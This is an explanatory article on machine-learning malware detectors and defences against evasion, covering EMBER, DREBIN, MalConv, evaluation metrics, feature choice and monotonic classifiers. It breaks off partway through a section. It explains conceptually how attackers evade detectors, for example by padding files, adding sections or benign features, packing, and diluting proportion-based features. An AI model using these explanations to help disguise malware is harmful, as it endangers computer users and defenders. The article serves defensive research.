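# Building expert knowledge into machine-learning malware detectors to resist evasion

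## How learned malware detectors work and how they are evaded

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a machine. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write by hand after taking a known sample apart (YARA rules are a widely used form). A signature usually catches only one small family of malware, and millions of new samples appear every day (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*). Since at least 2001, researchers have therefore trained classifiers on collections of malicious and benign programs, and many security companies now sell products that include one.

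A learned malware detector can flag malware that no analyst has seen before, but attackers adapt to it. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious program so that it still works but a trained detector labels it benign. One family of defences uses domain knowledge, which is what security experts know about file formats, program behaviour and attackers' options, as opposed to patterns that a model learns from data. Whether this helps depends on specific details, such as which bytes of a file Windows uses.

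A detector can use static analysis, which examines a file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the file in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and records what it does. Dynamic analysis observes the behaviour that makes malware malicious, but Raff and colleagues list practical problems: the sandbox takes a lot of resources to run, some malware detects it and behaves harmlessly, and it may differ from the machine the malware was written for. Commercial products combine the two methods. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, as far as outsiders can infer it. The product first checks a file against malware signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. A learned static detector then takes fractions of a second, and only files that remain doubtful go on to dynamic analysis, which takes several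 seconds per file.

### What is in the file

Windows programs and shared libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file opens with a DOS header, kept for compatibility with very old systems. Only two items in it matter to a modern program: a two-byte mark that identifies the file type, and a pointer to the real header further on (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial EXEmples*). The real header gives the target processor and similar facts. After it comes the "optional header", which every program needs despite its name. It holds the information that the loader, the part of Windows that brings a program into memory, needs to lay the program out.

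The section table comes next. It lists each section's name, its place in the file, its address in memory, and whether its contents may be executed or overwritten. The sections hold the code, the data and resources such as icons. The file also has an import table, which lists the functions it uses from other libraries. Programs generally open files or contact the network through such functions, so before anyone runs a program, the table gives clues about what it might do.

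The flexibility of the Windows executable format helps compilers, but it also gives attackers room to add content that has no effect on what the program does. According to Microsoft's reference for the section table, a section's size on disk must be a multiple of a fixed alignment value, typically 512 bytes. One file described in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) has a code section with 3,270 bytes of content that takes up 3,584 bytes on disk, or seven blocks of 512. The other 314 bytes are padding. Matt Pietrek's 2002 tour of the format in MSDN Magazine notes that data Windows does not load into memory, such as debugging information, can sit at the end of the file. It also notes that section names exist only for human readers, so a nonsense name works as well as the standard one. Raff and colleagues add that almost all the contents can be rearranged if the pointers to them are changed too.

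An Android app is a package that includes compiled code and a manifest, which declares the permissions the app wants and the components it contains. The declared permissions limit what the app can do. For example, an app without permission to send text messages normally cannot send any. A PDF is made of nested objects, and detectors often record the structural paths that lead to them. The number of possible paths is unlimited. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a PDF detector by Šrndić and Laskov that kept 6,087 paths out of more than nine million.

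### One file, from bytes to verdict

The file with the 314 spare bytes comes from EMBER, a public dataset of measurements on 1.1 million Windows files. Its record gives a size of 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions, no digital signature and 170 readable strings. The file's code section has an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compressed or encrypted content comes close to the maximum of 8.

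These measured properties are called features. A classifier needs the same number of features for every file, but one program may import ten functions and another a thousand. EMBER handles this with feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots, and two names occasionally share a slot. After this step, each file is a vector of 2,351 numbers.

Anderson and Roth trained a model of 100 small decision trees on such vectors. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and outputs a number. The sum of these numbers determines the file's score, which is higher for more suspicious files. Someone must then choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.871, the detector flags a file that scores 0.90 and lets through one that scores 0.85. In symbols, extraction φ turns a file z into a vector x = φ(z), the model computes a score f(x), and the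 detector labels the file malicious when f(x) is at least the threshold θ. Detectors that read raw bytes work the same way, but they learn φ along with f.

### Measuring detection and evasion

The threshold trades off missed malware against false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, a detector that flags 950 of the malicious files and 100 of the benign ones has a detection rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. For many uses 1% is far too high, and 0.1% is a common requirement.

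F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. Here precision is 950 out of 1,050, or 90.5%, and F1 is 0.93. F1 depends on the proportion of malicious and benign files. With 100,000 benign files and the same detection and false-alarm rates, the same detector would raise 1,000 false alarms and its F1 would drop to 0.64.

AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly when malware is rare. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. Their model ranked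 these against benign files with an AUC of 0.95. The area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which false alarms lower much more when malware is rare, was only 0.57.

Suppose an attacker modifies the 950 files that the detector caught, and the detector then classifies 380 of them as benign. The attack success rate is 380 out of 950, or 40%. The detector still catches 570 of the original 1,000 files, so its detection rate under attack is 57%. Counting every miss as an evasion and dividing by all 1,000 files would give an attack success rate of 43%, but that would include 50 files the detector had missed before the attack.

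### Features from experts, features from bytes

Experts in the file format designed EMBER's features. Five groups of features require parsing the file: general information, headers, imports, exports and sections. Three do not: counts of byte values, a joint histogram of byte values and local entropy, and statistics on readable strings. The 2024 version has 2,568 features and also covers some Android, Linux and PDF files. Its additions include 88 features for parsing errors and warnings, because malware packed or altered after compilation often does not parse cleanly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes that EMBER remains a standard feature definition and benchmark in academic work.

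For Android the long-lived equivalent is DREBIN. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, extract eight sets of text strings, four from the manifest (hardware, permissions, components, and the system events the app listens for) and four from the code (restricted calls, permissions actually used, suspicious calls, network addresses). Every string in the collection becomes a yes-or-no feature, about 545,000 of them. The model gives each feature s a weight w_s, adds up the weights of the features that an app has, and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold t:

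f(x) = Σ w_s over all features s in the app; malicious if f(x) > t.

On 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples this simple sum detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

The sum also shows how evasion can work without hiding anything. Suppose three suspicious features carry weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold is 1.5. The app scores 2.3 and the detector flags it. Add five features that are typical of harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.2, and the score falls to 1.3. The suspicious features are all still there. Changes that only insert content and remove nothing the malware needs are additive changes, and attackers like them because they are unlikely to break the program. (Monotonic classifiers, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, exclude this by construction.)

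Raff and colleagues designed their network, MalConv, to work without this expert preparation because malware often violates the format's specification, so a parser that can handle it is hard to write and must be updated as malware changes. MalConv reads up to about two million raw bytes. It maps each byte value to a short learned vector and runs 128 filters over successive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, which suits a format whose parts can move around, and computes a score from those 128 numbers. Trained on two million files, it reached an AUC of about 0.98 on two test sets from different sources.

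Anderson and Roth trained both kinds of model on the same files:

| Model | AUC | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.9991 | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| MalConv on raw bytes | 0.9982 | 92.2% | 97.3% |

The model using the experts' features did slightly better, with default settings and three hours of training, compared with ten days for the other model. Both rows somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because EMBER counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. Its makers admit that this makes for a "relatively 'easy' dataset". On the 2024 data, where a file counts as malicious if five unrelated products detect it, a similar tree model caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. All these figures measure performance when nobody is trying to evade the detector.

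### Why the size of a change matters little

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where an attacker alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's output. The natural constraint in that setting is a bound on the size of the change δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and defences aim to keep the output stable within it.

This limit matters little for programs, because the attacker has to preserve a program's function rather than its appearance. Hardly anybody looks at a program's bytes, so even a large change is unlikely to be noticed. A tiny change, however, may break the program. Windows needs two items in the DOS header, and the program will not start if either is altered, whereas a long run of meaningless data at the end of the file does no harm.

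Some known ways of changing Windows files to evade detection add content where the format has room, such as in headers, in padding, in new sections or after the last section. Packing compresses or encrypts most of the program until it runs, which hides much of what static analysis could measure. Packing alone is weak evidence that a file is malicious, because plenty of legitimate software is packed. To evade dynamic analysis, malware can delay or suppress its harmful actions. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which added content lowers the detector's score fastest. An attacker without that knowledge can submit variants and observe the verdicts, or practise on a substitute model. Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers they tested by altering only about 2% of the input bytes. The published evidence mostly concerns static detectors. As recently as 2026,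 Ponte and colleagues left the dynamic layer out of their attacks because no effective manipulations for it were available.

### Four constraints on a real attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) introduced the framework that most later work uses. It separates the feature space, which contains the vectors a detector receives, from the problem space, which contains real, working files. In feature space, an attacker looks for a change δ to a vector x that takes the detector's score f(x + δ) below the threshold. In problem space, the attacker has to find a sequence of edits T to the file z such that f(φ(T(z))) is below the threshold, where φ converts a file to its feature vector.

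Turning a feature vector back into a program is hard because the feature mapping φ has no inverse. There may be no program that produces a vector that would evade the detector. Editing a program also changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. For example, a new function call needs valid parameters and the code it depends on, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η. An attacker who aims for x + δ therefore ends up at x + δ + η, and η can raise or lower the detector's score.

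They then set out four constraints that any real attack must meet. Available transformations are the edits an attacker can make, which might include additions but not removals. Preserved semantics means the edited program still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice the edited program has to pass a set of tests, such as giving the same output for the same input. Plausibility means the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This matters because analysts do examine a fraction of files by hand and may notice something obviously artificial. Robustness to preprocessing means the attack still works after any cleaning the defender does before running the model, such as removing dead code.

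Earlier attacks look weaker by this standard. Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android detector by adding entries to the manifest, but a defender can detect and discard permissions that an app requests and never uses. An attack by Yang and colleagues may have altered what the apps did, which would explain why many failed to run properly. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack to satisfy all four constraints. It inserts working pieces of benign apps into malicious ones without removing anything, and takes a few minutes per app on average. Herzog and colleagues report that, even under these constraints, it produced an evasive variant of every malware sample in all four configurations tested.

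Pierazzi and colleagues also use their framework to prove that an attack on real files can exist only if one exists in feature space under the corresponding limits. A detector that withstands every permissible change to its feature vector therefore withstands every permissible change to the file. This guarantee depends on how accurately the defender describes the changes attackers can make, which takes domain knowledge. A detector that fails in feature space may still withstand every permissible change to the file, because the vectors that evade it may not correspond to any working program. Training it to resist such vectors wastes effort on attacks that cannot happen.

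### What a learner has no reason to find

Ordinary training does not push even a large network to learn which properties of malware are hard to change. It rewards the use of any property that separates malicious examples from benign ones, regardless of how easily an attacker could change it. Reading every byte of a file was no protection in itself. Kolosnjaji and colleagues evaded a raw-byte network in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), only months after MalConv appeared.

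Some detectors seem to rely partly on features that have little to do with whether a file is malicious. Raff and colleagues found that models whose benign examples came mostly from a clean Windows installation learned to recognise Microsoft files rather than benign ones. A PDF detector that Xu and colleagues attacked depended on the presence of font objects, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. In MalConv, which can read the whole file, about 60% of the regions that mattered most to the verdict were in the PE header.

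Detectors that use expert-designed features can also be evaded. EMBER's features include section names, which have no effect on execution, and attackers have evaded its tree model, though the attacks were more elaborate and required more computation. EMBER's designers chose features that distinguish malware from benign software, which does not ensure that those features resist tampering.

Demetrio and colleagues compared detectors and found that more training data, in one case over ten times as much, made no significant difference to robustness. Architecture did make some difference. Every attack they tried worked well on MalConv, but only those that shift the file's contents worked well on a network whose layers retain where in the file a pattern occurred. They thought that retaining position might be the cause, but did not isolate its effect. To improve robustness further, they proposed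 building expert knowledge into the learning process through constraints and loss functions.

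## Choosing features that are costly for an attacker to change

The simplest way to put expert knowledge into a detector is to choose which features it uses. If a detector never reads section names, an attacker gains nothing by changing them. It is difficult to find enough features that attackers can't easily change and that still separate malware from benign software.

The most explicit attempt started from an existing detector. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) turned the static properties and sandbox behaviour of 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal into yes-or-no features. These fell into 13 categories, such as the libraries a program imports, the files it opens and the internet addresses it contacts. They also tried to make the features harder to manipulate by grouping neighbouring internet addresses,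 so that moving to a nearby address changed nothing, and by replacing exact counts with wide ranges. These precautions protect against small changes, but an attacker can also make large ones. Zhong and colleagues later showed that an attacker who knew the model could evade detection by changing five features on average.

### Judging each feature by direction

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) worked out how an attacker could change each of these features. They assumed an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can make any number of changes, as long as each change is easy and does not risk breaking the malware. Under these assumptions, a yes-or-no feature can be hard to change, easy to change in one direction only, or easy to change in both directions. They dropped every feature that an attacker can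 easily change in both directions. Eight of the 13 categories remained, at least in part.

| Feature category | Decision | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Static imports | Kept | Add imports easily, but not easily remove them |
| Dynamic imports | Kept, merged with static imports | The same |
| File operations | Kept | Add pointless operations, but not easily remove needed ones |
| Processes started, altered or ended | Kept | Add more, but removing one may break the malware |
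| Changes to the registry (Windows' store of settings) | Kept | Add more, but removing one may break the malware |
| Packer detection | Kept as a single feature | Start packing, but stopping has a cost |
| Digital signatures | Kept for trusted signers | Strip a signature, but not obtain one |
| Verdicts of heuristic tools | Partly kept | Depends on the tool |
| File metadata | Dropped | Rewrite it |
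| Section hashes, entropies and resources | Dropped | Change them easily |
| Mutex names | Dropped | Rename or remove them |
| Network addresses | Dropped | Move to other addresses |
| Sequences of Windows calls | Dropped | Break them up with extra calls |

A program normally imports a library because it needs that library. An attacker can add unused imports at little risk, but removing one means finding another way to do the same job, which Incer and colleagues consider possible but not trivial. An import feature should therefore be easy to change from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and hard to change from 1 to 0.

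A feature is hard for an attacker to change only if it is defined in the right way. A program can list a library in its import table (a static import) or load it while running (a dynamic import), and an attacker can easily swap one for the other. If each type of import has its own feature, replacing a static import with a dynamic one changes the static feature from 1 to 0 and the dynamic feature from 0 to 1. Swapping back reverses both, so each is easy to change in either direction. Incer and colleagues merged them into a single feature that is 1 if the program uses the library by either route, so the swap leaves it at 1. However, the merged feature records only the library, whereas the static features of Miller and colleagues recorded individual functions. It therefore cannot distinguish a program that uses a library's riskier functions from one that uses its harmless ones.

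File operations follow the same logic. Ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author cannot easily avoid those operations, but adding pointless ones is easy. Counts of file operations needed more work. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, a program that writes 5 files has a 1 for the range from 3 to 8. If it writes 5 more, that feature falls to 0 and the feature for 9 to 26 becomes 1, so an attacker can switch off a feature simply by doing more. Incer and colleagues replaced the ranges with thresholds at powers of two: at least 1, at least 2, at least 4 and so on. At 5 files, those three features are 1. At 10 files, "at least 8" is 1 as well, and none has gone back to 0. (Some names in their list of the classifier's most-used features, such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4, look like ranges. The names may be left over from the older scheme, but if the features really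 are ranges, an attacker can switch them off.)

Mutex names and network addresses were excluded because an attacker can change them. A mutex is a named lock that programs use to coordinate. Some malware takes a particular mutex when it first infects a machine, to avoid infecting it again. The name can help to identify known malware, but the malware's author can easily choose another name and can usually do without the mutex. An attacker can also change the network address that a sandbox records by moving the server that controls the malware to a different host or hiding it behind a proxy.

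Incer and colleagues also dropped the whole category of Windows call sequences, which was a less obvious choice. Miller and colleagues had recorded runs of one, two and three consecutive calls. An attacker can break up the longer runs by adding a call that has no effect. But a run of one only records that a call is present, so it would seem to pass the same test as an import.

Incer and colleagues had to redefine the packer and signature features to make them hard for an attacker to manipulate. An attacker can easily switch from one packer to another, but malware that is already packed usually has a reason to be, so they replaced separate features for each packer with one for the presence of any packer. For signatures, they reversed the values, so that 1 means a program lacks a given signer's signature. An attacker can raise this feature from 0 to 1 by stripping a signature, but presumably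 cannot lower it by getting Microsoft to sign malware. Because anybody can create a key and sign a program with it, they included only signers who had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and checked that list by hand.

The procedure left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. An attacker can still easily increase most of them, so they are safe only in a monotonic classifier. The monotonic classifier that Incer and colleagues trained on these features detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 75% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features.

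Incer and colleagues justified these decisions by argument and did not measure how hard each change would be for an attacker, so a wrong judgement could leave the detector open to evasion. In Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025), Aditya Sood of Aryaka names two malware families, TrickBot and PlugX, that hide the names of the functions they use, which weakens features based on the import table. For PDFs, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) objects that attackers can often delete content with little effort. The decision to drop metadata looks safer. According to *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), many header fields reflect the compiler and build tools instead of malicious intent, so they may mislead a classifier even when nobody is attacking it.

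Researchers still use the one-way assumption. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) assumes that an attacker can make a file larger or add calls but cannot lower feature values without breaking the program. For one Windows dataset, it treats only 17 features as changeable. For an Android dataset, it lets the attacker switch on any of 16,978 features.

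### Grading the cost

Many features are neither free nor impossible for an attacker to change, so simply keeping or dropping each one is too blunt. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) have an expert grade the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The grades reflect money, loss of function and the risk of attracting attention. For example, a new domain name costs less than a new server, so a count of domain names is cheaper to raise than a count of server addresses. Each grade sets how far an attacker can move the feature in that direction. An attacker can move a feature with value x anywhere from x − l to x + h, where l is small if lowering the feature has a high cost and h is small if raising it does.

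These distances affect how a decision tree learns. A tree separates examples by comparing a feature with a threshold, and ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the training examples. Chen and colleagues assume that any example close enough to cross the threshold may do so, and they choose a threshold that still separates the examples well in roughly the worst case. In their illustration with six examples, the threshold ordinary training would pick classifies all six correctly, but two can cross it, so accuracy under attack is 67%. A different threshold misclassifies one example from the start, but no others can cross it, so accuracy is 83% with or without an attack.

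They tested the method on links that spammers post on Twitter, and the best of their 19 models raised the cost of evasion 10.6-fold compared with ordinary training. Allowing for larger changes by the attacker generally lowered accuracy and did not always improve robustness, so the expert's grades still needed tuning. The result is encouraging for detectors built on decision trees, but it is weak evidence of how well experts can grade malware features.

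### Why proportions are fragile

Adding content to a file can reduce a proportion but not a count. Suppose a detector has learned that a high share of a certain byte value is typical of malware, and 400 of a file's 10,000 bytes (4%) have that value. If an attacker adds 10,000 bytes with other values, the count is still 400 but the share falls to 2%. In general, when c of n bytes have the value and the attacker adds k others, the share goes from c/n to c/(n + k), which approaches zero as k grows. Adding bytes that have the value raises the share. The attacker can therefore move the feature in either direction without removing anything, so Incer and colleagues' test excludes it.

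An attacker can lower any bar in a histogram of proportions without removing anything from the file, because the bars add up to 1 and adding content that raises one bar lowers the others. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, recommend avoiding such features for this reason. Their example is the histogram of characters in a file's readable strings. An attacker may find it hard to remove a string but can easily add strings made of other characters.

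EMBER relies on several histograms of this kind. Anderson and Roth convert its two byte histograms to proportions before training because the file's size is already a separate feature. That is reasonable when nobody is attacking, since files with the same mix of bytes then look alike whatever their size. The histograms are also hard to give up because they need no parsing, which let Joyce and colleagues use them in the 2024 version for files that are not Windows programs. That version devotes fewer features to section names but adds every field of the DOS header, most of which Windows ignores.

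Averages are fragile in the same way, and using a total instead can solve the problem. A section of 1,000 bytes with an entropy of 7.5 bits per byte has a total of 7,500 bits. If an attacker adds 1,000 copies of a byte value that the section did not contain, the average falls to 4.75 bits per byte, and the section looks much less like compressed or encrypted content. The total, however, rises to 2,000 × 4.75 = 9,500 bits.

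Features that record only whether something is present avoid dilution, because adding content cannot make them false. Other features can still outweigh them, as happened to the suspicious features in the DREBIN example. Herzog and colleagues point out that a standard neural network has the same weakness, because its first layer also adds up the contributions of the features present. Resistance to evasion therefore depends on how the model combines features as well as on which features it uses.

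### Forty features against EMBER's thousands

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters. They considered an attacker who has a malicious program but not its source code, perhaps because they bought it from another criminal. Such an attacker can add sections to the file with ready-made tools, but generally needs the source code to remove a static import.

They selected 40 features by hand with this attacker in mind. Some are quantities that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in the file, each section's total entropy, the number of statically imported functions, and a count of keywords in those functions. Others are signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a modified DOS stub, the small program that follows the DOS header.

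EMBER contains features but not the files, so Gimenez and colleagues used actual programs. They trained each model on 12,000 malicious files from 120 families and 12,000 benign files. The test set had 55,000 malicious files from 550 other families and 4,611 benign files.

They then took 200 malware samples that the model had correctly flagged and ran eight attacks on each, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks, which came from a published research toolkit, preserve the program's function and use only the detector's output. The paper's robustness figures are plainly the share of samples that resisted every attack. Its stated definition, the proportion of decisions that at least one attack evaded, must be a slip, because the paper reports 0% robustness for the nearest-neighbour model on EMBER and explains that all attacks on that model succeeded.

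| Model | AUC, manual features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, manual features | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
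| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Switching the random forest to the manual features cut the number of evasive samples from 38 to 3 out of 200 and lowered its AUC by 1.6 points, which Gimenez and colleagues consider the best trade-off in the table. The nearest-neighbour model, which labels a file according to the most similar training files, improved most. The number of samples that evaded it fell from all 200 on EMBER to 13 on the manual features.

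Monotonic models had lower robustness and AUC than ordinary ones on EMBER. Features such as the histograms could explain this, because an attacker can lower them, and a monotonic model only guarantees that the score won't fall when a feature rises. On the manual features, both monotonic models resisted every attack, but their AUC was far lower than the ordinary models'. The ordinary models were already close to 100% robust, and with 200 samples a difference of two or three evasions could easily be due to chance. Even with no evasions in 200 samples, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

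The loss of detection is harder to judge, because Gimenez and colleagues do not report detection rates at low false positive rates. Their 4,611 benign files are too few to measure these reliably, since a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about five files. A loss of 1.6 points of AUC could be trivial or serious at the threshold a vendor would choose.

The manual features are fewer than EMBER's as well as different in kind, but earlier research suggests that using fewer features does not in itself make a detector safer. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, explain that selecting features for accuracy alone can make evasion easier, because an attacker then needs to change fewer of them. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may work just as well on ordinary mail and be much easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues instead choose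 the features that maximise G + λS, where G measures performance without an attack, S is the average minimum number of changes needed for evasion, and λ sets the balance between them. The gain is therefore more likely to come from the experts' choice of features than from the small number of them, though Gimenez and colleagues did not include the obvious control of 40 EMBER features selected for accuracy alone.

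How robust a detector appears depends as much on the attacks used to test it as on its features. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, replaced metadata that attackers can forge with signals that are harder to forge. F1 barely changed on two datasets (0.74 and 0.91 with the new signals, compared with 0.74 and 0.92 before), and the detector became completely immune to an attack on the metadata. This immunity was guaranteed, because the attack altered only features that the new version did not use.

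The test by Gimenez and colleagues was harder than that, since their features do register some of the changes that such attacks make, such as extra sections. But they used general-purpose attacks with a short time limit and did not design one against the 40 features. An attacker who knew the features could avoid the changes that count as signs of tampering, and one with the source code could also remove imports. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the features took a risk analysis and a good knowledge of attackers' abilities, so another domain would need its own expert. However, an automatic method in the same paper, which learns from example attacks, did about as well.

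The random forest that scored 98.5% also has no guarantee against evasion. An attacker can still raise the values of many of the 40 features, and ordinary training does not prevent a forest from treating a higher value, such as a larger number of imported functions, as a sign that a program is benign.

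## Classifiers whose malware score cannot fall when content is added

A monotonic classifier's malware score never falls when a feature value rises, whatever data it was trained on. For example, importing more functions can raise a program's score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

The exact definition compares feature vectors one value at a time. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as high in x′ as in x. A classifier f is monotonic if, for every such pair,

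x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Many pairs of vectors are not comparable in this way. If one program has 5 sections and 40 imports and another has 6 sections and 30 imports, neither vector is below the other, and the classifier can give either program the higher score. It can still learn how much each feature matters and which combinations matter, such as two imports that are harmless separately but suspicious together.

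### The guarantee

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotonic classifier resists evasion if its features are also monotonic. The threat model M here is the set of changes that the attacker can make to a file. Features are monotonic for M if none of these changes lowers any feature value. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The detector flags program P, so f(φ(P)) ≥ θ, where φ extracts the features and θ is the threshold.
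2. The attacker turns P into P′ by any sequence of changes in M. None of them lowers a feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
3. The classifier is monotonic, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). The score of P′ is therefore also at least θ, and the detector flags it too.

The second step of this argument holds whether the attacker adds one import or a million, with or without full knowledge of the model. Side effects make attacks on real files hard to plan, but they need no separate treatment here because the condition on the features covers every effect that a change has on them.

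The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector already flags. It also depends on the experts' description of M. If an attacker finds an easy way to lower a feature that the experts considered fixed, the second step fails.

Monotonicity is a slightly stronger property than a detector needs to resist attacks that add content. With a threshold of 0.871, a file whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.90 after content is added is still classified as malicious. Monotonicity rules out this drop, even though a robust detector could allow it.

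### Why benign programs get flagged

Suppose a linear detector flags any program that scores above 0. It gives a suspicious import a weight of +3 and each of several strings common in benign software a weight of −2. Malware with the import and none of the strings scores 3. If the attacker adds two of the strings, the score becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the detector lets the file through. If training forbids negative weights, the strings get a weight of 0, and the score stays at 3 however many the attacker adds.

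A benign program may legitimately use the same import and contain the same two strings. The original detector correctly scores it −1, but the detector without negative weights scores it 3 and raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 3 would prevent the false alarm, but the detector would then miss the malware.

More complicated monotonic classifiers have the same problem. The benign program has every feature of the malware plus two more, so any monotonic classifier must give it at least as high a score. A classifier that flags the malware will therefore flag the benign program too.

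An ordinary classifier can avoid the false alarm, but an attacker can then evade it by adding the two strings to the malware. This gives the malware the same feature vector as the benign program, so the classifier must label both the same way. The false alarm therefore results from the features as much as from the constraint. With features that an attacker can only increase, a detector can safely separate malware from a benign program only if the malware has something that the benign program lacks.

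Herzog and colleagues report the same trade-off among current Android detectors. The attacks they tested never evaded the monotonic detectors, but these often did much worse on unmodified apps, because benign features could not count as evidence that an app was harmless.

### Training under the constraint

For a linear model the method is simple. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, start from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant b. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps. They add one operation after each step, which resets any negative weight to zero. The trained model flags a file if

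w·x ≥ |b|, with every weight in w at least 0 and b below 0.

The constant must be negative because w·x is never negative, and the model would otherwise flag every file. The model therefore classifies a file with no suspicious features as benign. Benign examples still matter during training because they determine how much suspicious evidence the model should require.

A neural network needs the same restriction in every layer. Each layer computes σ(Wh + b), where h is the output of the previous layer, W contains the weights and σ is a fixed function that preserves order. If W has no negative entries, raising a value in h cannot lower any of the layer's outputs. These outputs are the next layer's inputs, so raising an input feature cannot lower the final score. The constants in b can be negative because an attack does not change them.

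Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, points out that when features are yes-or-no, a network with non-negative weights learns a monotonic boolean function, a rule that can be written with "and" and "or" but without "not". It can learn "flag if the program imports A and writes to B", but not "flag if the program imports A, unless it also imports C". An attacker would exploit that kind of exception by adding C. Kouzemtchenko also tried softer restrictions, hoping to recover the lost accuracy.

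Decision trees have no weights to restrict. When a tree splits on a feature, programs with lower values go left and those with higher values go right. A monotonic tree must give the left branch the lower output. Checking this only when the split is made isn't enough, because a later split could give part of the left branch a higher output than part of the right.

Libraries for boosted trees prevent this by passing bounds down the tree. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM did this at the time. If a split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, the midpoint, 0.45, becomes an upper bound for all later outputs on the left and a lower bound for all later outputs on the right. Raising the feature then can't move a program to a lower output. A boosted model adds up the outputs of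 many trees, so if no tree's output can fall when the feature rises, the total can't fall either.

The midpoint rule preserves monotonicity but is stricter than necessary. In an example by Auguste and colleagues, one group of points on the left has a true value of 0.7, but the rule limits it to 0.45. A looser bound, based on the right branch's actual outputs, allows 0.5. A slower method that works out which parts of the tree constrain each other allows 0.7 without violating monotonicity.

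Some of the accuracy that monotonic trees lose is therefore due to the training method rather than the constraint, though the amount may be small. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the best new method reduced the model's error measure by up to 1% early in training and about 0.1% later. Auguste and colleagues expected larger gains with larger trees, but they did not test their methods on malware.

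XGBoost, another widely used library, lets the user set the constraint separately for each feature, according to its documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*. A value of 1 means that the output may only rise as the feature increases, −1 means that it may only fall, and 0 leaves the feature unconstrained. This is useful for malware detection because the proof needs the constraint only on features the attacker can change. The model can safely treat any other feature as evidence that a program is malicious or benign. The documentation warns that trees can be unnecessarily shallow when a fast training mode considers only a few split points, because the constraint may rule out all of them.

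### What it cost on a million Windows programs

Incer and colleagues, whose choice of features the previous section described, used XGBoost and constrained every feature they kept. VirusTotal had scanned their 1.1 million programs a total of 5.7 million times from 2011 to 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it.

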